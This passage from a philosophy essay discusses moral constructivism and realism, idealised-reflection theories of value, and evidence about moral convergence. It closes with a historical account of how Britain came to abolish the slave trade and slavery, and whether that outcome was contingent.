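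Chappell objected in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer then. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he may care about how pain feels rather than what day it is.

To separate the two, Chappell asks Indy to choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine would ensure that he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

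This seems a good objection to Street's use of Indy. The added details made the case less strange by replacing the strange preference with an ordinary one. She can still say that someone who chose Tuesday, understood everything and never regretted it would not be making a mistake. But she would then be relying on her theory, and the example would no longer help make that theory attractive.

Her method does better with the other harmless eccentrics. Human mathematicians spend their careers on prime numbers, and volunteers lend their computers to the search for larger ones, and nobody thinks they are mad. In the parable, the sorters have great leaders, national quarrels and gemstone art. The more we hear about them, the less absurd they seem. But we also need to imagine a sorter who lets a child drown rather than interrupt work on a heap of 103, and this detail doesn't make the sorter's aim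 any easier to accept.

More detail doesn't help with Caligula either. Street accepts that if he were perfectly coherent, he would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Her theory also allows the rest of us to have conclusive reasons to lock him up. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such implications were a reason to keep objective moral standards. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, which takes the realist side, says he presented a choice between those standards and a view on which genocide could be acceptable. Street replied that realists can't explain how we would know the objective standards, so the choice favours her side. If she is right that they can't explain this, realists who say Caligula is mistaken must also admit that, for all they know, their own moral views are mistaken.

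Constructivism also has trouble with people who reject it. A realist might believe that she ought not to torture anyone, and that this would still be true if she had Caligula's values. If the belief fits with everything else she thinks, constructivism seems to imply that it is true. But constructivism also implies that with Caligula's values she ought to torture people. Chappell concludes that the theory is consistent only if no coherent point of view could include realism, and Street accepts that she has to defend this very strong claim. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that the claim is inconsistent with Street's own view of reasons for belief, which she also takes to depend on a person's point of view. Street could avoid the contradiction by saying that people settle only what they ought to do in their actual circumstances. Chappell answers that constructivism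 would then not explain what anyone ought to do in other circumstances.

### The sorters are just as sure

A realist sorter would say that heaps matter whatever anyone wants, and that humans sadly can't see it. Her beliefs are consistent, and it is as obvious to her that a heap of 103 is worth building as it is to us that pain is worth avoiding. According to the symmetry argument, we have no more right to our confidence than she has to hers, because each side can offer the other only its own starting points. This is a problem only for people who think that she and we are making rival claims about the same truth. Street and Yudkowsky don't think this, so they can let both sides keep their confidence.

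Street compares human realists to people who insist, without independent evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery. If there are a million coherent systems of value and only one is correct, the chance that ours is correct seems to be one in a million. She says the realist is probably among the losers, along with Caligula and the man who counts grass. Her argument also depends on the claim that the causes of our values had nothing to do with moral truth.

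Chappell replies that she has no basis for these odds. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how a fair draw works, but no such draw determined the moral truth. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and he sees nothing incoherent in thinking so. Two people can be equally confident without having equally good evidence. If one witness saw the thief and another dreamed about him, both may be sure who did it, but we shouldn't give their testimony equal weight.

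Chappell also separates two kinds of luck. If I guess the answer to a chemistry question, I am lucky to be right, but if I learned chemistry at a good school I was lucky to attend, my answer isn't a guess. He admits that we might have grown up with crazy values and never noticed, but he thinks the right response is to be glad that we didn't. He adds that nobody doubts that the sun will rise tomorrow just because there could be a mind that expects it not to.

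But the sorter can say all of this too. She thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that prime heaps are good than that they are worthless, and she is glad she wasn't born human. We can find out which of the two witnesses was at the scene, but if we ask which species has seen what matters, each will point to its own values. Street complains that a realist who argues this way merely repeats that her judgements are reliable, without giving any reason to think so.

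Chappell accepts that his defence is circular and won't convince a sceptic. He says that even the correct view would have to be defended this way, since any view has to start from what seems true to the people who hold it. Parfit made a similar point: we couldn't show that a clock tells the right time without assuming something about the time, but this doesn't show that the clock is wrong. However, we can check a clock against the sun or against other clocks that work in different ways, whereas we can check our deepest values only against our other values. The sorter is in the same position with hers.

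Chappell's reply seems to stop the symmetry argument from refuting realism. The existence of confident rivals doesn't by itself force us to treat every view as equally likely, and a realist who already thinks that pain is objectively bad can go on thinking so. But the reply gives someone who is undecided about realism no reason to become a realist, because someone could defend heaps to an undecided sorter in the same way.

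We would learn nothing from meeting a perfectly coherent sorter that we couldn't learn by imagining her. By contrast, if my thermometer reads 20 degrees and yours reads 25, I have a reason to check mine, whereas an imaginary thermometer gives me none. Chappell thinks this is because the two thermometers are supposed to work in the same way, so your reading is evidence that mine has gone wrong. A perfectly coherent sorter doesn't work in the same way as we do, so her disagreement isn't a sign that we have made a mistake by our own standards.

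Parfit was more worried by disagreement with actual people. He did not think the fact that we might have lacked the ability to recognise moral truths was a reason to doubt that we have it. But if many actual people would still disagree deeply with us under ideal conditions, he could not see how we could rationally believe that only we had this ability, and he asked, "How could we be so special?" He therefore thought realists like him had to show that people would not disagree so deeply under those conditions.

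## Whether careful reflection leads different people to the same view

Rawls gave the best-known account of careful moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice*, where he called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently when she is calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other and checks whether the revision has caused new conflicts. She reaches equilibrium when she finds nothing left to revise, although a new case may start the process again.

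Sidgwick looked for axioms he could hold fixed, but reflective equilibrium leaves every belief open to revision, so a firm judgement about a single case can overturn a principle. The American philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that people should also consider background theories, such as those about what persons are or how societies work. He called the result wide reflective equilibrium, and hoped that some moral disagreements would turn out to depend on disagreements about those theories, which might be easier to settle.

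### A coat and two children

In a 1972 essay on famine, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer compared people who don't give to charity with someone who lets a child drown in a pond to keep his clothes clean. Suppose that Maya finds all three of these claims plausible:

1. You must ruin your new coat if that is the only way to save a child who is drowning in front of you.
2. How far away a child is makes no moral difference.
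3. You may buy the coat instead of giving its price to a charity that would save a distant child.

Suppose also that the coat costs $5,000, that the charity needs that much to save a child who will otherwise die, and that distance is the only difference between the two cases that could matter. Claims 1 and 2 then imply that Maya must give the money away, but claim 3 is that she needn't. She can consistently hold any two of the claims but not all three, so she has to give one up, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

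If she drops claim 3, she gives away the $5,000. But she has another $5,000 in the bank, and the charity could save another child with it. The same reasoning applies until she has almost nothing left, which conflicts with her judgement that she may keep enough for a decent life. So she revises claim 1 to say that she must save a child unless she has already given up a great deal. Then she applies the new principle to the pond case. If she has ruined thirty coats this year, may she walk past the thirty-first child? If she thinks not, she has to revise something again.

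If she drops claim 2 instead, she will want a reason why distance matters. She might decide that what matters is being face to face with the child, and then she would have to think about a child she can see only on a screen. She could also drop claim 1 and hold that nobody has to help strangers, however easy it is. Few people would accept this, but it involves no contradiction.

The order in which people consider such claims can affect which ones they accept. If people take the three claims one at a time and reject any that conflicts with those they have already accepted, each person will accept the first two and reject the last. Since any of the three can come last, these people could end up with three different moralities, even though they considered the same claims, knew the same facts and made no mistakes in logic.

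Maya can instead go back to claims she accepted early on and give up whichever claim she is least sure of. If she is almost certain of claim 1, fairly sure of claim 2 and doubtful about claim 3, she will drop claim 3 whatever order she considers them in. But this works only if her confidence doesn't depend on the order. If she had spent years working out her duties to distant strangers from claim 2, she would probably find it harder to give up than on the day she first heard it. Someone else may also have been surer of claim 3 from the start. Rawls knew of this problem and left open whether one person's considered judgements would lead to the same principles as another's.

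### Defining what is right by ideal reflection

A realist can treat careful reflection as a way of finding out what is right. On this view, even the best possible reflection might lead to the wrong answer. Other philosophers think an answer is right because ideal reflection leads to it, so ideal reflection could not lead to a wrong one.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a theory of this kind in 1952. He imagined an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no passions or interests that favour anyone in particular, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. For Firth, to say that slavery is wrong is to say that any such observer would disapprove of it. The theory doesn't require such an observer to exist, but it matters whether all of them would react the same way, and they might not, because normal people differ in temperament. An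 observer with a strong sense of pity and one with a strong sense of order could know the same facts about a runaway slave and feel differently about the captain who hides him.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), bases his theory on what people would want if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent as she can. Smith claims that all such people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. If he is wrong, his theory implies that nobody has moral reasons, so it depends on convergence even more than Firth's does.

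Some philosophers drop the demand for convergence and let each person's ideal self determine what is valuable for that person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines a version in which something is valuable for me because I would value it after some process of idealisation. On this view, people can be mistaken about value even if no facts about value are independent of them. Carlsmith's example is Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows he could save several lives with the money. If he would donate the money after vividly imagining what those lives are like, then buying the piano is a mistake by his own standards.

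Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which writers on LessWrong applied to Putin, combines the two approaches. He proposed it in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent machine, which would work out what everyone would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". The machine would act on those wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The proposal can therefore work despite considerable disagreement, but the more those wishes conflict, the less the machine would do.

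### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked what justifies the idealisation in theories like these. Sobel explains this challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) with Enoch's example of a watch. If I want to know the time, I should make sure my watch has a good battery, because there is a correct time and a watch with a dying battery may not show it. But if the watch determined the time, so that it was noon whenever the watch read noon, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, realists have a good reason to trust calm and well-informed people, who are more likely to get the moral facts right. Someone who thinks the ideal person's reactions create the moral facts can't give this reason.

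Someone who bases value on desire could say that the theory needs idealisation to reach plausible verdicts. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. If whatever we want is good for us, the marriage would be good for her, which is hard to believe. But Enoch thinks it is ad hoc to fix the theory by switching to what she would want if she knew more. In his view, people base value on desire because they want what is good for someone to be connected with what actually moves her, and she doesn't have the better-informed desires. He allows that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value has a better answer.

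Sobel replies that idealisation makes sense even when there is no independent fact to discover. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would have her rinse her mouth between flavours, vary the order and make sure that she hadn't just brushed her teeth. We can see that these steps improve the test without knowing which flavour she ought to prefer, because they help ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream alone. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it. Her desire would be more truly about the marriage itself if she knew what it would be like.

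This seems to answer Enoch's objection about information. Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Sobel has pointed out a limit to the information any ideal self could have. For example, nobody can compare all the first kisses she might have had, because after the first few she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

A more serious limitation is that these theories idealise more than information. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play. Sobel's argument explains why Denny should vividly imagine the lives he could save. It doesn't explain why Firth's observer must be free of passion, since a furious abolitionist may know as much about slavery as a calm one. Nor does it obviously explain why Smith's fully rational person must make her desires coherent. She might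 know precisely what two incompatible careers would be like and want both.

### Too many ideal selves

Carlsmith thinks a further problem would remain even if Enoch's were solved. The many ways to idealise a person may produce selves with different values. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her. If her idealisation includes reading everything, she will end up an egoist and think that the novel opened her eyes. Before reading it, she would call that brainwashing. She can't decide between these descriptions by asking which matches her true values, because the idealisation was supposed to determine what those are.

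The difficulty remains even if our captain's ideal self has read every book, because the order may matter. He might become an abolitionist if he read a former slave's memoir before the egoist novel, but stay as he is if he read the novel first.

A theorist therefore has to say which idealisation counts, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do this. The first is to look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but Maya could have all the information and still not know how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition about the coat. Simple theories have often turned out to be true in physics, but Carlsmith sees no reason for her to copy the standards that work there if there is no independent moral truth for a simple theory to match.

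Each person could choose their own procedure for reflection. But someone may be as unsure about how to reflect as about what to do, and may be wrong to trust the method they like. Some people would choose to close their minds early and never learn the facts. If we object that they would choose differently if they were better informed, we are using another idealisation to judge theirs.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealised version of the person would choose. This is circular unless we say how to idealise her, and a procedure can too easily produce people who approve of it. The altruist who has read the novel, for example, will be glad that she read it. Carlsmith imagines trying to avoid this problem by adding more checks, so that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking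 each step. But he sees no reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years.

A defender of these theories can hope that any captain who learned enough would reach the same view about the runaway, whichever book he read first. Carlsmith allows that this may be true, though nobody has shown it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write about the long-term future, doubt that people would converge so neatly.

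A more modest reply is that these theories can tolerate some disagreement among ideal selves. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those selves disagree about much else. This seems to me enough to preserve the idea of moral error in clear cases, but it doesn't help Denny if half of his ideal selves would buy the piano.

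Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our ideal selves as advisers and decide how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self. In his view, we form our values partly by choosing them, and reflection alone cannot determine them. A realist will find this unsatisfying, because it also leaves the captain free to reject the ideal self that would have hidden the runaway.

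### Evidence from philosophers

Nobody has observed an ideal reasoner, but professional philosophers have had more practice at moral reasoning than most people. In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this practice protects philosophers from being swayed by the order in which they read moral cases, an influence almost everyone would disown. They gave an online test to 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics. In one case, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Participants rated how good or bad each action was, and the researchers varied which case came first.

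People who read about the push first tended to judge diverting the trolley more harshly and were therefore more likely to rate the two actions the same. Order also affected judgments about harming people and failing to help them, and about cases of luck, such as when two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills somebody. The effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other two groups. Near the end of the test, participants answered questions about general principles, such as whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The order of the earlier cases affected which principles the philosophers endorsed.

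In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it were just as susceptible.

These results give us reason to doubt that we can learn what ideal reasoners would think by asking experts. They also suggest that real people can be affected as Maya was in the simple version of her reflection, since an accident of order affected a judgement about a case and then a principle. But the participants were taking a test and did not have unlimited time. A philosopher who learned that she would have answered differently in another order could think about both orders and try to correct for the difference. The experiments don't show whether ideal reasoners would all correct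 for it in the same way.

Philosophers still disagree about ethics after years of thought. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers took part in a 100-question survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran for the website PhilPapers. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. They disagreed much more about which moral theory is correct. About 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties that can forbid an action even when it would have the best results, and 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only results matter. Some chose more than one theory.

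The survey shows that training and reflection have not yet produced agreement about moral theory, but not that they couldn't. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kant's theory, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Philosophers also agree more about some practical questions than about theories. In the same survey, about 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, though they split almost evenly over eating meat. But these majorities are also weak evidence about what ideal reasoners would conclude, because most participants have similar educations and work in similar places, which could itself explain their agreement. If they had all trained in a medieval monastery,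 they would probably have agreed that abortion is impermissible.

Other researchers have looked for disagreements that better information wouldn't remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the American philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found differences between their basic moral attitudes and those of white Americans that he couldn't trace to different beliefs about the facts. It also describes how the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen tried to explain why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a culture of honour, in which a man may respond harshly to a small insult. Many settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a reputation for revenge discouraged people from stealing cattle.

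The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think that a Northerner and a Southerner might still disagree about such violence under ideal conditions, since neither seems to be ignorant of any relevant fact. The realist David Brink has a reply to cases like this, because he also counts too little systematic reflection as a shortcoming. The psychologists didn't test whether Southerners would still defend a violent response, or Northerners still condemn it, after comparing that judgment with the rest of their moral views.

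### Would lasting disagreement refute realism?

If some moral disagreements would survive every improvement in people's information and reasoning, Smith's theory would be false, because he defines moral reasons by what all fully rational people would want. It would also be a problem for Firth, who defines wrongness by the reaction of every ideal observer. Realists who think moral truth is independent of anyone's reactions are in a better position, since two people can disagree forever about a question that has a correct answer.

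Mackie thought that moral disagreement was evidence against objective values. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round, and that such explanations are better than the hypothesis that most societies perceive objective values badly. His explanation implies at most that we don't need moral facts to explain why people disagree, which doesn't mean that there are none. Concluding from lasting disagreement that realism is false requires a further premise. The British philosopher David Wiggins suggested one, that if something is true, people will come to agree on it in favourable circumstances.

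Realists can reject this premise, but if nobody could discover the moral facts even under the best conditions, those facts would be no use to the captain or to anyone trying to advise him. Most realists therefore prefer to say that people can discover some moral truths, and that disagreement would remain only on the hardest questions. Some add that those questions may have no determinate answer, because they involve vague ideas or values that we can't compare. But if a question had no answer, we would expect the most careful people to notice and stop arguing, yet philosophers go on confidently defending their opinions on the questions that divide them.

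Disagreement might also undermine our knowledge of moral facts without casting doubt on whether they exist. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that I don't know something if someone else denies it and I have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that I am. On this view, a philosopher who thinks eating meat is wrong doesn't know that it is, because equally capable and well-informed people disagree. Parfit's question about how we could be so special raises a similar worry. But McGrath's argument applies only to questions on which competent people are fairly evenly divided, so it doesn't threaten the belief that pain is bad. It also doesn't imply that nobody could ever know whether eating meat is wrong.

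Such arguments may also prove too much. Philosophers disagree about free will and about whether numbers exist, but few people conclude that these questions have no true answer. The PhilPapers survey shows that they disagree about moral realism too. If lasting disagreement among competent people shows that a question has no true answer, and disagreement about moral realism would last, then anti-realism isn't true. An anti-realist can avoid this conclusion by explaining why moral disagreement is special. Mackie tried this by saying that scientists disagree because they have too little evidence, but this doesn't distinguish ethics from the rest of philosophy.

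Lasting disagreement would make realism less attractive, because a realist would have to explain why some people can see the moral truth and others who reason just as well can't. But the disagreement wouldn't by itself refute realism.

### Agreement without reasons

Realists sometimes treat growing moral agreement as evidence for their view. Smith notes that moral argument has helped to end entrenched disagreements such as the one over slavery, and takes this as a reason to expect fully rational people to reach the same moral views. The American philosopher Michael Huemer claims more broadly that opinion on war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage has moved in the same direction across almost the whole world, and that the simplest explanation is that people have been discovering what is right.

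Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people can come to agree without responding to any good reason. In a 1930s experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people in a dark room a spot of light that seemed to move. Their descriptions of its movement were very different at first, but grew more alike once they had to give them in front of a group. Hassan suggests that people were afraid of standing out, and that this fear may be stronger in moral discussions, where a dissenter risks looking wicked. Even when people change their minds during an argument, the argument may not be the cause. In another study he cites, young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman.

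People also have practical motives to agree. A football team needs its players to wear the same colour, but which colour matters little, and some moral rules may be useful in the same way. Rulers can also impose agreement. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states paid a special tax that they could avoid by converting, and Scandinavian nobles had political and economic reasons to become Christian. The converts' descendants grew up with the new norms and believed them sincerely.

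Huemer thinks a collection of accidents like these couldn't explain why opinion has moved in the same direction on so many questions. Hassan replies that a single cause could explain it without any moral facts. Nietzsche, for example, thought the weak in Europe had come to value equality out of resentment, as a protection against the strong. Similar hierarchies elsewhere would produce similar resentment, so one would expect the value of equality to spread to more places and more areas of life. Hassan doesn't claim that Nietzsche was right, but he thinks the mere possibility of such explanations blocks the inference from agreement to realism.

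This goes a little too far, because a rival explanation has to be reasonably plausible, not just possible, before it weakens the case for Huemer's. Huemer also has a point when he says that anti-realists can't treat disagreement as evidence against realism while denying that agreement is evidence for it. If finding disagreement would make realism less probable, finding agreement has to make it more probable, though the two effects needn't be the same size.

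Suppose I think realism is 50% likely. I think the probability of growing agreement is 90% if realism is true and 80% if it is false, because trade, conformity and conquest tend to make people think alike anyway. If agreement has grown, my confidence in realism should rise only to about 53%. If it hasn't, my confidence should fall to about 33%. So Hassan can accept Huemer's principle and still say that agreement is very weak evidence for realism.

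If I thought people were unlikely to come to agree unless they were responding to good arguments, I would replace the 80% with a far lower number, and agreement would count for much more. Hassan limits his claim to ordinary people and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence. For either group, choosing a sensible number requires knowing why people changed their minds.

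## How slavery came to be condemned, and whether it had to be

Historians have studied the turn against slavery more closely than most other moral changes. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other country's. Within two generations, Parliament had banned the trade and then slavery itself in most of the empire, and the Royal Navy was stopping other countries' slave ships. If better reasoning ever changed a society's morals, this should be one of the clearest cases.

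### The arguments were old

Around the year 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Gregory told owners that God had given people power over animals but not over each other, and he asked what price anyone could put on a being made in God's image. He objected to owning anyone at all, however kindly, but his sermon had no visible effect on slavery in the Roman Empire.

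In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a protest against slavery to their local meeting of Quakers, a Protestant group. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, and reminded their readers how much they would dread being enslaved by the Turks. The local meeting thought the question too weighty to decide and passed it to a larger meeting. That meeting passed it to a still larger one, which declined to give a judgement.

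Even people who accepted slavery seem to have felt that it needed defending. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Roman lawyers conceded that slavery was against nature and based it on the customs of nations instead. Brown told 80,000 Hours that seeing the problem takes no great moral insight, and that where we find defences of slavery there must also have been attacks on it. In the sixteenth century, for instance, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. But Brown finds no movement against slavery as such before the eighteenth century. Christians and Muslims objected to the enslavement of people of their own faith.

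Being enslaved didn't always lead people to condemn slavery in general either. Brown mentions some West African princes who traded in slaves until they were captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and went back to trading slaves. They seem to have concluded only that slavery was wrong for people like them.

Some of the reasoning did change in the eighteenth century, mainly because the defences of slavery got weaker. Owners had often said that captives in a just war could have been killed, so enslaving them was a mercy. By the middle of the century, critics such as the French philosopher Montesquieu had made this argument look ridiculous, though owners could still answer that slavery made them rich. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown gives more weight to the weakening of these defences, and to a new respect for strong feeling, than he did in his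 book *Moral Capital* (2006).

### From a Quaker rule to two Acts of Parliament

Quakers owned and traded slaves too. But they had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, so members who thought slavery conflicted with Quaker pacifism and simplicity could keep saying so. The most flamboyant was Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados. At a meeting in New Jersey in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of blood-red juice, splashing the slaveholders around him. In the following decades, many Pennsylvania Quakers worried that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and giving up slaves became a way to show that they were still a distinct people. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers resolved to expel anyone who went on owning slaves.

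Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, wanted non-Quakers to follow the same rule. He sent pamphlets throughout the colonies and England, and when American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament, he asked why Africans didn't have those rights too. Wealthy London Quakers approved of the Americans' rule, which required little of them, but they were reluctant to annoy the government by lobbying for it. They finally petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, as the American war was ending.

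In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, a young Cambridge graduate, travelled around the ports collecting evidence for it. The campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and many families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. About a hundred petitions reached Parliament in 1788. In 1792 there were 519, with roughly 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. But the House of Lords dropped the matter, and fear of the French Revolution soon made most reforms look dangerous.

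The campaign got another chance in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died. Several long-standing opponents of the slave trade joined the next government, which lasted only about a year. They had come to power for other reasons, but abolition was one of the few things they could agree on. The Commons backed it by 283 votes to 16, and it became law in March 1807.

Many campaigners expected slavery to die out once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they called for a register of slaves, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate emancipation. Late in 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and rose in revolt, and the brutal reprisals shocked many people in Britain. Slaveholders then lost many of their allies in Parliament through the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote.

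In 1833, after petitions with more than a million signatures, Parliament passed an Act to free about 800,000 enslaved people. When it took effect in 1834, only the youngest children became free immediately. The others had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without pay, until 1838. The owners received £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and the people they had owned received nothing.

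The payment shows that Parliament had accepted little of Gregory's old argument that nobody can own a person. If he was right, the planters had lost nothing that was ever theirs. But many members of Parliament sympathised with people about to lose legal property, and worried about what kind of property might be taken next.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

For more than a century, British writers told this story as a triumph of conscience. The historian Eric Williams disputed this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that Britain's new industrialists then turned against the planters. In his view, the West Indian colonies were in decline after American independence and relied on tariffs that kept out cheaper foreign sugar, while manufacturers wanted free trade. Williams thought that a glut of sugar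 helped to explain why Parliament acted in 1807 and again in 1833.

The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title implies that abolishing the slave trade was something like economic suicide. He found that the West Indies accounted for a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than before the American Revolution. Britain had recently conquered Trinidad and part of Guiana, where planters had plenty of unused land and wanted more slaves to work it. Revolution had also ruined the sugar industry of Britain's greatest competitor, Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. A government that cared only about profit should therefore have expanded the slave trade.

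Wyman-McCarthy says in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about declining profits, although his claim about free-market ideas has held up better. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Even in Barbados, where slavery had become less profitable, the planters did not call for emancipation. Abolitionists sometimes promised that free workers would produce more, but the planters said that the plantations would do badly without slaves, and Brown thinks the planters were largely right.

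This is good evidence that Parliament didn't end slavery to save money, but economic change could still have mattered by altering who had power. A Manchester mill owner in 1833 could support emancipation without profiting from it. He owned no slaves, he may have resented the people who had grown rich by owning them, and since the Reform Act his town had elected its own members of Parliament. He also gave up very little by signing a petition for emancipation in the West Indies, since his mill could still use cotton picked by slaves in Mississippi.

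### A political moment that made opposition useful

Brown began by observing that people seldom act on their moral beliefs. On his way to work in New York, he passes homeless people lying on warm grates, thinks it shouldn't be like this, and then remembers that he is late. He thinks many eighteenth-century Britons responded to slavery in the same way, so he wanted to explain why some of them began to act against it.

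He argues that a quarrel over America made opposition to slavery useful. When the colonists demanded liberty, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves there. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but their accusations made slavery something people could be blamed for, when it had been accepted as a fact of life. If owning slaves was shameful, opposing slavery could show that a person or a country was virtuous. This appealed to the British, who had just lost a war to slaveholders and wanted to think they deserved an empire.

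Different groups then found their own uses for the cause. It helped Quakers define themselves and evangelicals make piety fashionable, and Clarkson hoped to make his name by it. Brown doesn't think this made them insincere, though he says Benezet was the only participant who had no other purpose that mattered to him at least as much. Most of the people who signed petitions had nothing to lose, so it was easy for a householder in Nottingham to tell a canvasser that they were against slavery.

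Brown's explanation works only if many people already knew the old moral objection to slavery, and at least half believed it, before the political quarrel began. The British taunts would not have embarrassed the colonists if nobody had thought slavery was wrong, and nobody could have gained a reputation for virtue by opposing a trade that was considered harmless, such as the trade in wool. The explanation therefore doesn't show that moral beliefs had no effect, or that abolition was really about national vanity.

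### Whether abolition might never have come

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's research to support a more dramatic claim, that slavery might still be legal and common today, even with modern technology, if the campaign against it had never happened. According to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown emphasises the unusual moment that followed the American war, whereas MacAskill emphasises the choices activists made in that moment.

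Brown has put his own view in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says he is only denying that today's consensus against slavery was a natural result of modernisation, not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He has most consistently held that the least likely step was the formation of a movement in the 1780s. He thinks some kind of legislation was much more likely once a movement existed. He also thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which is a weaker claim than MacAskill's.

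If a campaign like Britain's had only a one-in-ten chance of starting in any given century, its start in the 1780s would have been surprising, but the chance of one starting at some point in a thousand years would be about 65%. If the chance per century were one in a hundred, the chance over a thousand years would be only about 10%. MacAskill needs the chance per century to be closer to one in a hundred, or a reason to think that slaveholding societies would have fixed their values in place before a campaign could start. We can't determine which number is right from Brown's evidence that the 1780s were unusual.

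The 80,000 Hours show notes also argue that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements to have appeared over the centuries, but only one persistent effort to ban slavery ever got started. This is some evidence of contingency, although Britain's campaign spread so widely that it may have pre-empted others. The Industrial Revolution also started only once, and Brown finds it less surprising than abolition. If industrialisation tends to cause abolition, we would expect one of each, in the same country at about the same time, which is what happened. Brown admits that historians still have work to do on the connection.

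Brown disputes the common claim that industrialisation would have ended slavery because slaves are inefficient in factories, useless for skilled work and replaceable by machines. Slavery, Brown argues, has always had other uses. Owners have wanted slaves for sex, for household service and as a display of wealth. Rulers have raised captive boys as soldiers, and slaves filled many government posts in the Roman Empire. Industry and coerced labour can also coexist, at least for a while, as they did when Nazi Germany used millions of forced labourers in an advanced industrial economy.

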